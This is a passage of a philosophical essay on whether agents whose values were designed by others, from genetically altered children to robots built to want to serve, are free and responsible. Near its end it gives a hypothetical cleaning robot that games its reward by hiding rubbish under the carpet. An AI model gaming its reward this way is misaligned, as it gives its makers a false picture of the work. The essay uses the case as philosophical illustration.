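He also does not object to every kind of maker. He says a person's origin must lie in something that no other person controls, such as God or nature. God is not one of our equals, so depending on God does not make one human being subordinate to another. But a parent who takes over God's role is supposed to be the child's equal.

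Habermas's argument applies less easily to values than to talents. On his account, Iris won't feel alienated from her own life if she comes to share her parents' ambition. A clinic that could choose her values could therefore leave her with no complaint by making her love music, so she would suffer less if it designed her values as well as her talents.

Habermas considers an extreme case in which a design covers someone's entire biological identity, and compares this to making a golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. Such a person couldn't object that she would rather have been different, because no part of her identity would be independent of the design. He says other people could still object for her. Ernie is in much the same position. Anyone who objects on his behalf must object to what Diana did, since Ernie himself feels nothing wrong.

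### Chance, training and genes

Habermas reports an objection from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy. Neither Iris nor Tessa chose her genes, so why should it matter to either of them whether those genes came from a designer or from chance? Pugh's *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) quotes a ruder criticism from John Harris, a British philosopher who favours enhancement, who said that Habermas's arguments come from a "bamboozled mind".

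Habermas answers that we can hold a designer to account. Iris can ask her parents why they gave her a gift for music and not for athletics, whereas nobody has to answer for a gift that came by chance. This gives Iris someone to complain to, but it doesn't show that her gift is any less her own than Tessa's would be. Habermas also sees that the difference would disappear once parents could choose genes, because leaving them to chance would then be a choice too. Tessa could ask her parents why they hadn't given her a better memory.

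Other critics, including Allen Buchanan and his co-authors in *From Chance to Choice* and the philosopher Nicholas Agar, compare genetic design with education. Agar argues that if genes and environment matter equally to how people turn out, we should judge attempts to change either in similar ways. The legal scholar John Robertson asks why parents may hire special tutors for a child, or even give her growth hormone, but may not alter her genes.

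The comparison between genetic design and education is most persuasive when the education is intense. Parents who want a tennis champion may drill their daughter for hours a day before she is old enough to accept or refuse. By the time she can object, they may have settled the course of her life. Habermas replies that if such training really is irreversible, we can criticise it on the same grounds as genetic design, so it can't be used to excuse that design. This is consistent, but it makes the test whether a person can later revise what others did to her, not whether they used genes or upbringing. Some upbringings fail that test, as do some genetic changes.

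Other genetic changes might pass it. Pugh cites Nick Bostrom's suggestion that later generations will have the technology to undo what their parents chose. If Iris could have the alteration reversed, she could respond to her parents' plan after all.

A more familiar reply is that genes influence people without dictating what they do. Metapsychology's review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* objects to his phrase "genetic programming" because the genome is only one of many resources that shape an organism. Pugh thinks critics who accuse Habermas of genetic determinism have misread him. Habermas says explicitly that his argument doesn't depend on how far genes fix behaviour, since Iris is troubled by knowing that someone else had a plan for her. The reply still has some force, because if the alteration only made the violin easier to learn, Iris could leave her talent unused and study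 insects, as people do with talents they get by chance.

Pugh's own objections are to the claim that a person needs an unplanned beginning. Curing a genetic disease in an embryo also replaces chance with a decision, yet Habermas allows it. Habermas could reply that a cure doesn't impose anybody's particular values, but Pugh points out that people disagree about what counts as health. Some deaf parents, for example, would not regard giving their child hearing as a cure.

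Parents also influence a child's development in the womb, for example through the mother's diet. Pugh cites research suggesting that playing music to a foetus can benefit the child. We don't think such influence prevents the child from seeing herself as the author of her life. Pugh suggests that people may each become the author of their life later, when they can assess their values and desires for themselves. If so, Iris could be as much the author of her life as Tessa.

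Some defenders of enhancement would limit parents to traits that help with almost any plan of life, such as a good memory. Habermas answers that being unable to forget can be a curse. Pugh replies that bedtime stories could also do harm, by making a child deeply melancholy, but parents are right to read them because the likely effect is good. The defence based on generally useful traits works better for memory than for values, because a good memory is as useful to a violinist as to an entomologist, while ambition or piety favours some ways of living over others.

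Pugh doesn't claim to have refuted Habermas, and he agrees that a child who hated her own enhancement would have a serious problem. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) reviews two decades of criticism and still finds the argument from autonomy promising.

### A girl wrongly told that she was designed

Suppose Tessa's cousin forges a letter from the clinic, and Tessa comes to believe that her parents had her genes altered. Whenever she plays well, she thinks of their plan. She feels less like the author of her life, just as Iris does, although Tessa's genes came from chance. If Tessa's self-understanding suffers as much as Iris's, the cause must be what the girls believe, because only Iris had a designer.

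Conversely, if nobody ever tells Iris about the clinic, she will not have these thoughts, even though she had a designer. Habermas agrees that the conflict arises only if she knows. He says it would be wrong to spare her by hiding such an important fact about her life. That may be true, but it is an objection to the parents' secrecy rather than to their choice of genes.

Being designed may still be important. A man who wrongly believes his wife is unfaithful may suffer as much as one whose wife really is, but we wouldn't conclude that infidelity itself is harmless. The belief hurts him because he thinks infidelity matters. Tessa is likewise upset because she thinks it matters whether someone designed her, and her distress doesn't show whether she is right.

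In a passage Habermas quotes, Buchanan and his co-authors observe that we might feel differently about limits our parents chose than about limits set by nature, even if the chosen limits were no greater. Many people may feel this way, but we would still need a reason to think the feeling is justified.

Habermas's point about consent could give Iris a complaint that doesn't depend on what she knows. Her parents made a permanent choice about her for their own purposes, and they had no good reason to assume that she would agree. But this complaint may not depend on her having a designer either. Suppose another couple pays a clinic to alter their embryo, but the clinic takes the money and leaves the embryo alone. Their daughter's genes come from chance, but she can make almost the same complaint as Iris, because her parents tried to do the same thing to her. If so, the complaint is about how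 the parents treated their child, not where her talents or values came from.

### Power over later generations

C. S. Lewis was concerned with values themselves. In *The Abolition of Man*, a short book of lectures from 1943, he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others, with nature as the instrument. An aeroplane, for example, gives its owners power over other people, whom they can bomb or refuse to carry.

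Lewis applied this to time as well. Each generation limits what the next can do. If one generation learned to give its descendants whatever values it liked, the descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines were, because their ancestors would have decided how those machines were used. Only a few planners within that generation would hold this power, so the final conquest of nature would mean that they ruled everyone who came after them.

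Parents and teachers have always passed on values, but Lewis thought that in the past they also obeyed the values they taught. He compared them to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. He thought the new planners would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Lewis added that planners who put themselves above all inherited values would have only their strongest impulses to guide them. Those impulses would come from causes such as heredity, digestion and the weather, so nature would ultimately control the planners and everyone they designed.

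That last step is doubtful, because a planner could choose honesty for other people while being honest herself. The step also makes designers less distinctive, because if Diana's wishes came from her digestion, Ernie's values would go back to blind causes just as Bernie's do. But Lewis's claim about power doesn't depend on this step, since honest planners would still have enormous power over everyone born later. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Habermas quotes, warned similarly of "the future bondage of the living to the dead".

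Natural selection also shapes later generations without their consent. Lewis therefore needs a reason to treat people's power over later generations differently from equally strong influences that nobody controls.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom offers such a reason. On this theory, a person is free when nobody dominates her. Someone dominates her if he has unchecked power to interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never uses it.

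Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, retells Pettit's example of a slave with a benevolent master. The master could prevent anything the slave wanted to do, but never interferes. Most people would still say the slave is not free. He can do as he likes only because his master happens to be in a good mood, and the slave has reason to keep him in one.

Pettit accepts that natural obstacles reduce what we can do, but denies that they dominate us. A flood may keep a farmer at home as effectively as a jailer would, but the farmer doesn't have to flatter it or worry that it will change its mind about him. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* criticises Sparrow's doubts about extending human life and says that being natural has no moral significance in itself. Pettit can agree, because denying that natural obstacles dominate us doesn't commit him to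 thinking they are good.

Evolution therefore can't dominate anyone, whereas a designer who keeps her power over someone can. But being dominated doesn't seem to reduce a person's responsibility. If the kind master's slave robs a neighbour for his own reasons, the slave is still to blame. Black also had Jones in his power, yet Jones seems blameworthy for shooting Smith.

### The God machine

Sparrow uses Pettit's theory against Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who defend moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biological means to make people behave better or have better motives. According to Sparrow, they argue from the example of people who are kind by nature. If determinism is compatible with freedom, then choices that a drug determines can be free too. If determinism is incompatible with freedom but naturally kind people are still free, then a biological tendency towards kindness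 must be compatible with freedom, and it should not matter whether a drug produced it.

Sparrow replies that freedom also concerns relations between people. Borrowing from Habermas, he says that a teacher who tries to make a boy more generous owes him reasons and must be open to the boy having a better argument. Someone who secretly gives the boy a drug treats him as an object. Sparrow thinks the drug makes the boy less free even if it has the same effect on his brain as the teaching.

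But Sparrow also says that whether people act freely is partly a question of whether we may hold them responsible. The example of the thieving slave shows that this doesn't follow from Pettit's theory. If the teacher makes one boy generous and the drug makes another generous, and both boys are equally able to assess their new generosity, we need another argument for giving one of them less credit.

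Savulescu and Persson also imagine a God machine that monitors everyone's thoughts. It changes someone's mind only when he is about to do something seriously immoral. They argue that people who never choose to do serious wrong remain free, because the machine never changes their minds. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, compares this thought experiment to a Frankfurt case, with the machine in the position of Black, the would-be intervener.

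Sparrow answers that these people are like the slave. A machine that can remove a desire to murder could remove any other desire by the same methods, so everyone lives under its power, including people whose desires it never changes.

Whether this is domination depends on who controls the machine. If a government could order it to stop people from wanting to protest, that government would dominate its citizens. If the citizens had chosen the machine, could inspect it and could switch it off whenever they liked, it would be harder to say that they had a master. If a mineral in the water made murderous desires fade, people would be just as unable to murder, but nobody would dominate them. In this case, replacing the designer with a blind cause changes the verdict about freedom, even if it doesn't change anyone's responsibility.

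Harris instead objects that people need the "freedom to fall", the ability to choose wrong and act on that choice. On Pugh's reading, Harris thinks the machine undermines responsibility because good acts will happen whatever people decide, so their decisions make no real difference to the world. That reasoning would also excuse Jones, since Smith would have died whatever Jones decided. Pugh adds that Harris has not adequately explained why the freedom to do serious wrong is worth more than preventing that wrong.

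Persson and Savulescu (2016) accept in *Enharrisment*, a reply to Harris, that the God machine undermines freedom. They say it is therefore not a moral enhancement in their sense, and that genuine moral enhancement need not make anyone less free. It is reasonable to distinguish a drug that helps people feel sympathy from a machine that overrules their decisions, but this doesn't fully answer Sparrow's objection, because officials who could force people to take the drug would still dominate them. Sparrow would not object on this ground if people chose the drug themselves. He agrees that self-medication can even increase autonomy by helping people act on the desires they most want to have.

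Sparrow says Savulescu and Persson also argue that preventing serious harm could justify some loss of freedom. He can't rule this out in principle, but he doubts governments would use the technology so carefully. He expects it to be easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons.

Pugh also doubts that objections based on relations between people are compatible with Neil Levy's parity principle, which is roughly that changing someone's mind by acting on her brain is not worse in itself than changing it through her surroundings. Pettit's theory can be compatible with the principle, because someone with unchecked control over every school and newspaper would also dominate people. But Sparrow would then have to stop treating biological methods as a special threat to freedom and instead object to unchecked power of any kind.

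### When the designer is gone

Domination requires someone who now has the power to interfere. If Diana dies after making Ernie, nobody has this power over him, so she no longer dominates him, even though he will still do everything she planned. But readers who excuse Ernie will probably do so whether or not Diana survives, so domination can't explain their verdict.

Lewis and Jonas might say that the dead can still rule the living. A man's will can leave his daughter a house on condition that she never marries, and so influence her life for decades. But the will has this power only because living executors and courts enforce it. If they can change its terms as they please, they dominate her now. No executor enforces Ernie's values, so they last only as long as he keeps them.

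A defender of Pettit could say that Diana dominated Ernie when she made him, because nothing checked her choice. But Ernie did not exist while she was choosing, so she had no one to dominate. It seems better to say that she had unaccountable power to decide who would exist and what he would be like. We may have good reason to prevent anyone from having such power, but this doesn't mean that Diana dominates Ernie throughout his life.

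Habermas would see the relationship as more lasting, because Iris could never have been her parents' designer, and the change they made would still be part of her even if they died. But the permanence of the change also limits the parents' power. They can't undo or alter it once Iris is born, so they can't use it to threaten her or to demand anything further.

Making the change reversible would answer Habermas's complaint but could create the problem that worries Pettit. Pugh points out that Iris might have to wait years before doctors accepted her consent to a reversal, and her parents might refuse theirs until then. If the clinic could also adjust her values whenever her parents asked, she would have to please them to remain the person she was. She would be free of their power over her only if she alone could decide whether to reverse the change.

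## Artificial agents whose makers chose their values

Engineers routinely decide what a machine will aim at, whereas parents can't yet order a child with particular values. Whether any machine could be responsible for what it does is a separate question. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, say that on the majority view, present-day robots and AI systems aren't moral agents. Most of the dispute about how a machine's origins affect its responsibility therefore concerns imagined machines with all the mental capacities of a responsible adult. If such a machine did something wrong, it is unclear whether the fact that someone else gave it its values would excuse it.

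### A robot that lacks nothing

People who deny that robots could be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as feeling. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers can always promise to build it into the next model. They therefore grant that a robot might have consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values, and argue that it still might not be responsible, because of how it came to have them. They first set out the argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), using Mele's account of what makes a value authentic:

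1. A robot will do nothing unless someone gives it something to aim at. Even a robot that learns for itself needs an objective, such as a reward function, which is a rule that scores results so that the robot can learn to score higher.
2. This aim works as one of the robot's values, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it.
3. On Mele's account, a value isn't authentically someone's own if she is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. A value is compelled only if she can't give it up.
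4. Programmers compelled the robot to have its original aim, and that aim guides everything it learns later. So the robot isn't responsible for acts that are rooted in it.

A bypassing view doesn't obviously apply to a robot that is still being built, because the robot has no powers of assessment to bypass. Hakli and Mäkelä rely instead on Mele's example of a devil who creates an agent with built-in values that it can never give up. Mele thinks it is reasonable to call these values compelled, even though the devil bypasses nothing. This reasoning may not excuse Ernie, though, since Diana gave him ordinary human powers to reconsider what he cares about.

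Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate those powers with a soldier's son who takes on many of his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His values came from another person, as a robot's do, but Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether we could even imagine a robot abandoning its values as he did.

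### Values that people did not choose either

One objection is that people also owe their values to things they didn't choose, such as their genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside causes don't rule out autonomy, which depends on the kind of cause. They say people can be autonomous even in a deterministic universe if their choices come from their own authentic goals and values.

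*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether machines could be responsible, argues that this reply misses the objection. The reply would answer someone who thinks that determinism excuses everybody, but Frankfurt and Fischer reject that view and believe that a designed agent's values can be its own. To answer them, Hakli and Mäkelä need a difference between a robot's history and an ordinary person's that excuses the robot but not the person.

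Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that another agent chose the robot's values, but they say that this isn't essential to their argument, because on Mele's account the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. This makes the objection harder to answer. Natural selection has helped give many mothers a love for their children that they couldn't give up if they tried. If a blind cause can compel someone to have a value, it is hard to see why this love isn't compelled. A mother who lied to the police to protect her son would then have the same excuse as the robot.

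Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that she has other values to weigh against her love, whereas all the robot's wants may derive from one aim. This difference is important, but it concerns how much an agent can revise its values, whoever or whatever supplied them. An engineer might build a robot that could give up any of its aims, and a freak storm might leave a woman with a single aim that she could never give up. By this test, the robot would be better placed to be responsible than the woman.

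In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that a designed agent can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility. He examines philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and finds that each allows for such an agent, although some would place much tighter limits on how engineers could build it.

### Does evolution protect people from designers?

*Artificial Moral Agency* proposes a difference that does depend on other agents. On this proposal, someone isn't responsible for an act if its causal source is another agent's action. Deery and Nahmias's theory defines an act's causal source as the earlier factor most strongly linked to it. Blind causes never excuse anyone on this proposal, so the thesis accepts that Beth could be responsible for her new devotion to work if an electrical field had changed her values, although she isn't responsible when the dean's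 brainwashers change them.

Unlike Waller's principle, this proposal doesn't require the other agent to intend the act. Suppose Diana wants only to influence Ernie, but foresees that implanting his zygote in Mary will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. According to the proposal, Diana has also manipulated Mary.

Ordinary parents are not usually the causal source of what their children do, because random and evolutionary processes determine a child's genes at conception. The thesis adds that evolution continues to protect people from manipulation after birth. For example, humans evolved to crave sugar and salt and to react to danger, and nobody can easily remove these dispositions. To be the causal source of someone's act, a manipulator must outweigh both that person's reasoning and their evolved motives. The thesis says that almost all artificial agents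 lack this protection because nothing in them competes with their designers' choices. It accepts that people can lose the protection too, as someone raised from birth in a cult might.

This fits the twin studies, which found little sign that parents pass on their values except through genes. But evolved motives can also help a manipulator. If Diana wants Ernie to steal a wallet, the human desire for money makes that easier. Resistance can also come from a designer. If one engineer made a robot stubborn, a second engineer would find it harder to change, but that stubbornness wouldn't make the robot autonomous under the thesis.

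The thesis even holds that limits on what an agent can do, such as being unable to fly or survive underwater, undermine its autonomy if a designer imposed them but not if evolution did. This is hard to believe. If a woman and a robot both fail to save a drowning child because neither can go underwater, they have the same excuse, whoever or whatever set the limit.

If the proposal is right, engineers might produce a responsible machine by letting it evolve. The thesis recommends this but says current methods of artificial evolution probably leave the designer as the stronger cause. Belyaev's foxes illustrate the problem, since his team chose which ones bred. To avoid being the causal source of their machines' actions, engineers would have to give up much of their influence over which machines survived.

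Musiał, who also writes about artificial persons, suggests giving an agent desires at random. The thesis replies that the engineers would still have written the list of possible desires. Generating the desires themselves at random, instead of picking them from a list, would probably not produce a coherent agent. Even a coherent agent would have had no more say in a desire picked by lottery than in one picked by an engineer. The lottery would put the agent in Bernie's position instead of Ernie's, and whether that makes anyone more responsible is still in dispute.

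### Companies and loosely designed machines

Companies, like machines, are artificial agents that people design. A company's founders choose its goals and set up its procedures, yet we often blame companies for what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä think groups can't be responsible in their own right, because they exist to serve their members' purposes and always remain under their members' control. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be responsible and tries to explain why machines usually can't.

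Courtenage distinguishes restricting what an agent can do from controlling what it can want. If a villain leaves a man only a choice between different ways of harming someone, the man may still be to blame, as long as he genuinely wants to cause harm. But if the villain has altered the man's mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything else, he isn't to blame. Courtenage thinks a machine's design controls what it can want. He compares it to covert non-constraining control, Kane's term for what the planners of Walden Two do. Designers need to be confident that a machine will pursue their goal, so they have to influence how it chooses.

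A company differs from a machine because its choices depend on those of its members, whose wills its founders didn't design. The members might introduce an environmental policy that the founders never wanted. A machine might rewrite its own program, but Courtenage replies that it would use the values its makers gave it to decide what to change, so it would never escape their influence.

The same seems true of people. Suppose Hannah's devout parents taught her not to doubt their church. If she begins to question it anyway, she has to rely on judgement that her genes and upbringing gave her. If the machine is excused because it can't step outside its design, we need a reason not to excuse Hannah, who can't step outside her past.

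Courtenage also doubts that chance would make a machine responsible for what it does. A woman who rolls a die to decide what to do is responsible because she decided to use the die, whereas a machine that relies on a random process does so because of its design.

But Courtenage allows that a sufficiently general design might leave room for responsibility. He imagines a robot whose makers give it the goal of making people happy by being happy itself. They give it a broad definition of happiness and let it learn the rest from the happy people it meets. Courtenage compares this with Garnett's view that educators can influence us without making us unfree, provided their influence is weak enough. He doesn't say how weak a design's influence would have to be. If he is right, engineers and teachers differ only in how tightly they control the result, and some engineers might control it less tightly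 than Walden Two's planners do.

The makers of a system that learns already have much less foresight than Diana. They may intend it to have broad traits, such as driving safely or being helpful, but Hakli and Mäkelä say that even programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever its camera shows a tidy floor, and it learns to push rubbish under the carpet. Its makers chose the reward but neither intended nor foresaw this habit. Unlike parents, they can change the reward and train another copy from the beginning. If the robot were capable of responsibility, Waller's principle would not excuse it, because nobody intended it to hide the rubbish. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would still excuse it, because the habit comes from an aim that other people gave it.

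### A robot that wants to serve

Some writers ask whether engineers would wrong a robot by choosing what it wants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends using artificial creatures with roughly human intelligence as unpaid labour, including, controversially, those designed to want to serve. Critics object that if this were permissible, engineering humans to be eager to serve would be too. Petersen answers that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong.

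His later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, takes up the same case. IEET, an institute for technology ethics, describes its thesis as the claim that a robot could be a full moral person and still be designed as a dedicated servant. People don't choose to enjoy eating or to want company, and we don't usually say that these desires belong to evolution. The same reasoning answers the objection that if engineers made a robot, Lana, who loves doing laundry, her love of laundry would belong to them. *Artificial Moral Agency* lists Petersen among the writers who answer worries about design in this way. On their view, a rule that disqualified Lana because her desires came from outside would disqualify us too.

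The reply is strong against the complaint that Lana didn't choose her first desires, but weaker against the complaint that her makers left her almost no chance of wanting anything else. Chomanski develops this second complaint in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), which argues against creating obedient servants with human-level intelligence. He says that programmers who give such a servant an overwhelming desire to serve leave it with practically one choice of career. It may be able to reflect on this desire, but it would find it almost psychologically impossible to live differently. The programmers have treated how it will live as their choice, which Chomanski calls manipulative.

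Musiał goes further, arguing that intentionally designing an artificial person is always manipulative because designers "actually cannot" respect the rational capacities of the person they design. His objection resembles Habermas's complaint that Iris, whose parents had her genes altered, could never have argued with them about their plan. But Hannah's parents also taught her not to lie before she could reason about lying. Chomanski's version better distinguishes design from upbringing, because most parents leave much of a child's future open and Lana's makers don't.

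Both men direct their accusations at the designers. According to *Artificial Moral Agency*, neither thinks that an artificial servant must lack autonomy, because the accounts of autonomy they use disregard an agent's history. Lana could therefore govern her own life and be responsible for what she does, even though her makers acted badly.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems came to have moral status, so that their interests mattered for their own sake, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. He has in mind systems that are roughly as sophisticated as humans but have no desires unrelated to their servitude. Lana would fit this description only if she wanted nothing except to do laundry for other people. Few human upbringings could produce anyone like that, since even a child raised to take over the family business will usually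 want friends and time to play.

Bales thinks the autonomy of AI systems that want to promote the good, a case Petersen had discussed, would be impaired too. So the complaint can't just be that somebody else benefits from Lana's work.

We can test how much the maker matters by imagining similar agents without one. Suppose explorers discover intelligent creatures whose ancestors survived by cleaning other animals' nests in return for food. The creatures now want only to clean. They are as clever as Lana and find it just as hard to want anything else, but no one intended them to be this way. If their narrow desires leave them with less control over their lives than we have, Lana lacks the same control for the same reason, and her designers' intentions don't reduce it further. If the creatures are autonomous, it is hard to see why Lana isn't. Unlike them, though, Lana has makers she can call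 to account, as Iris does.
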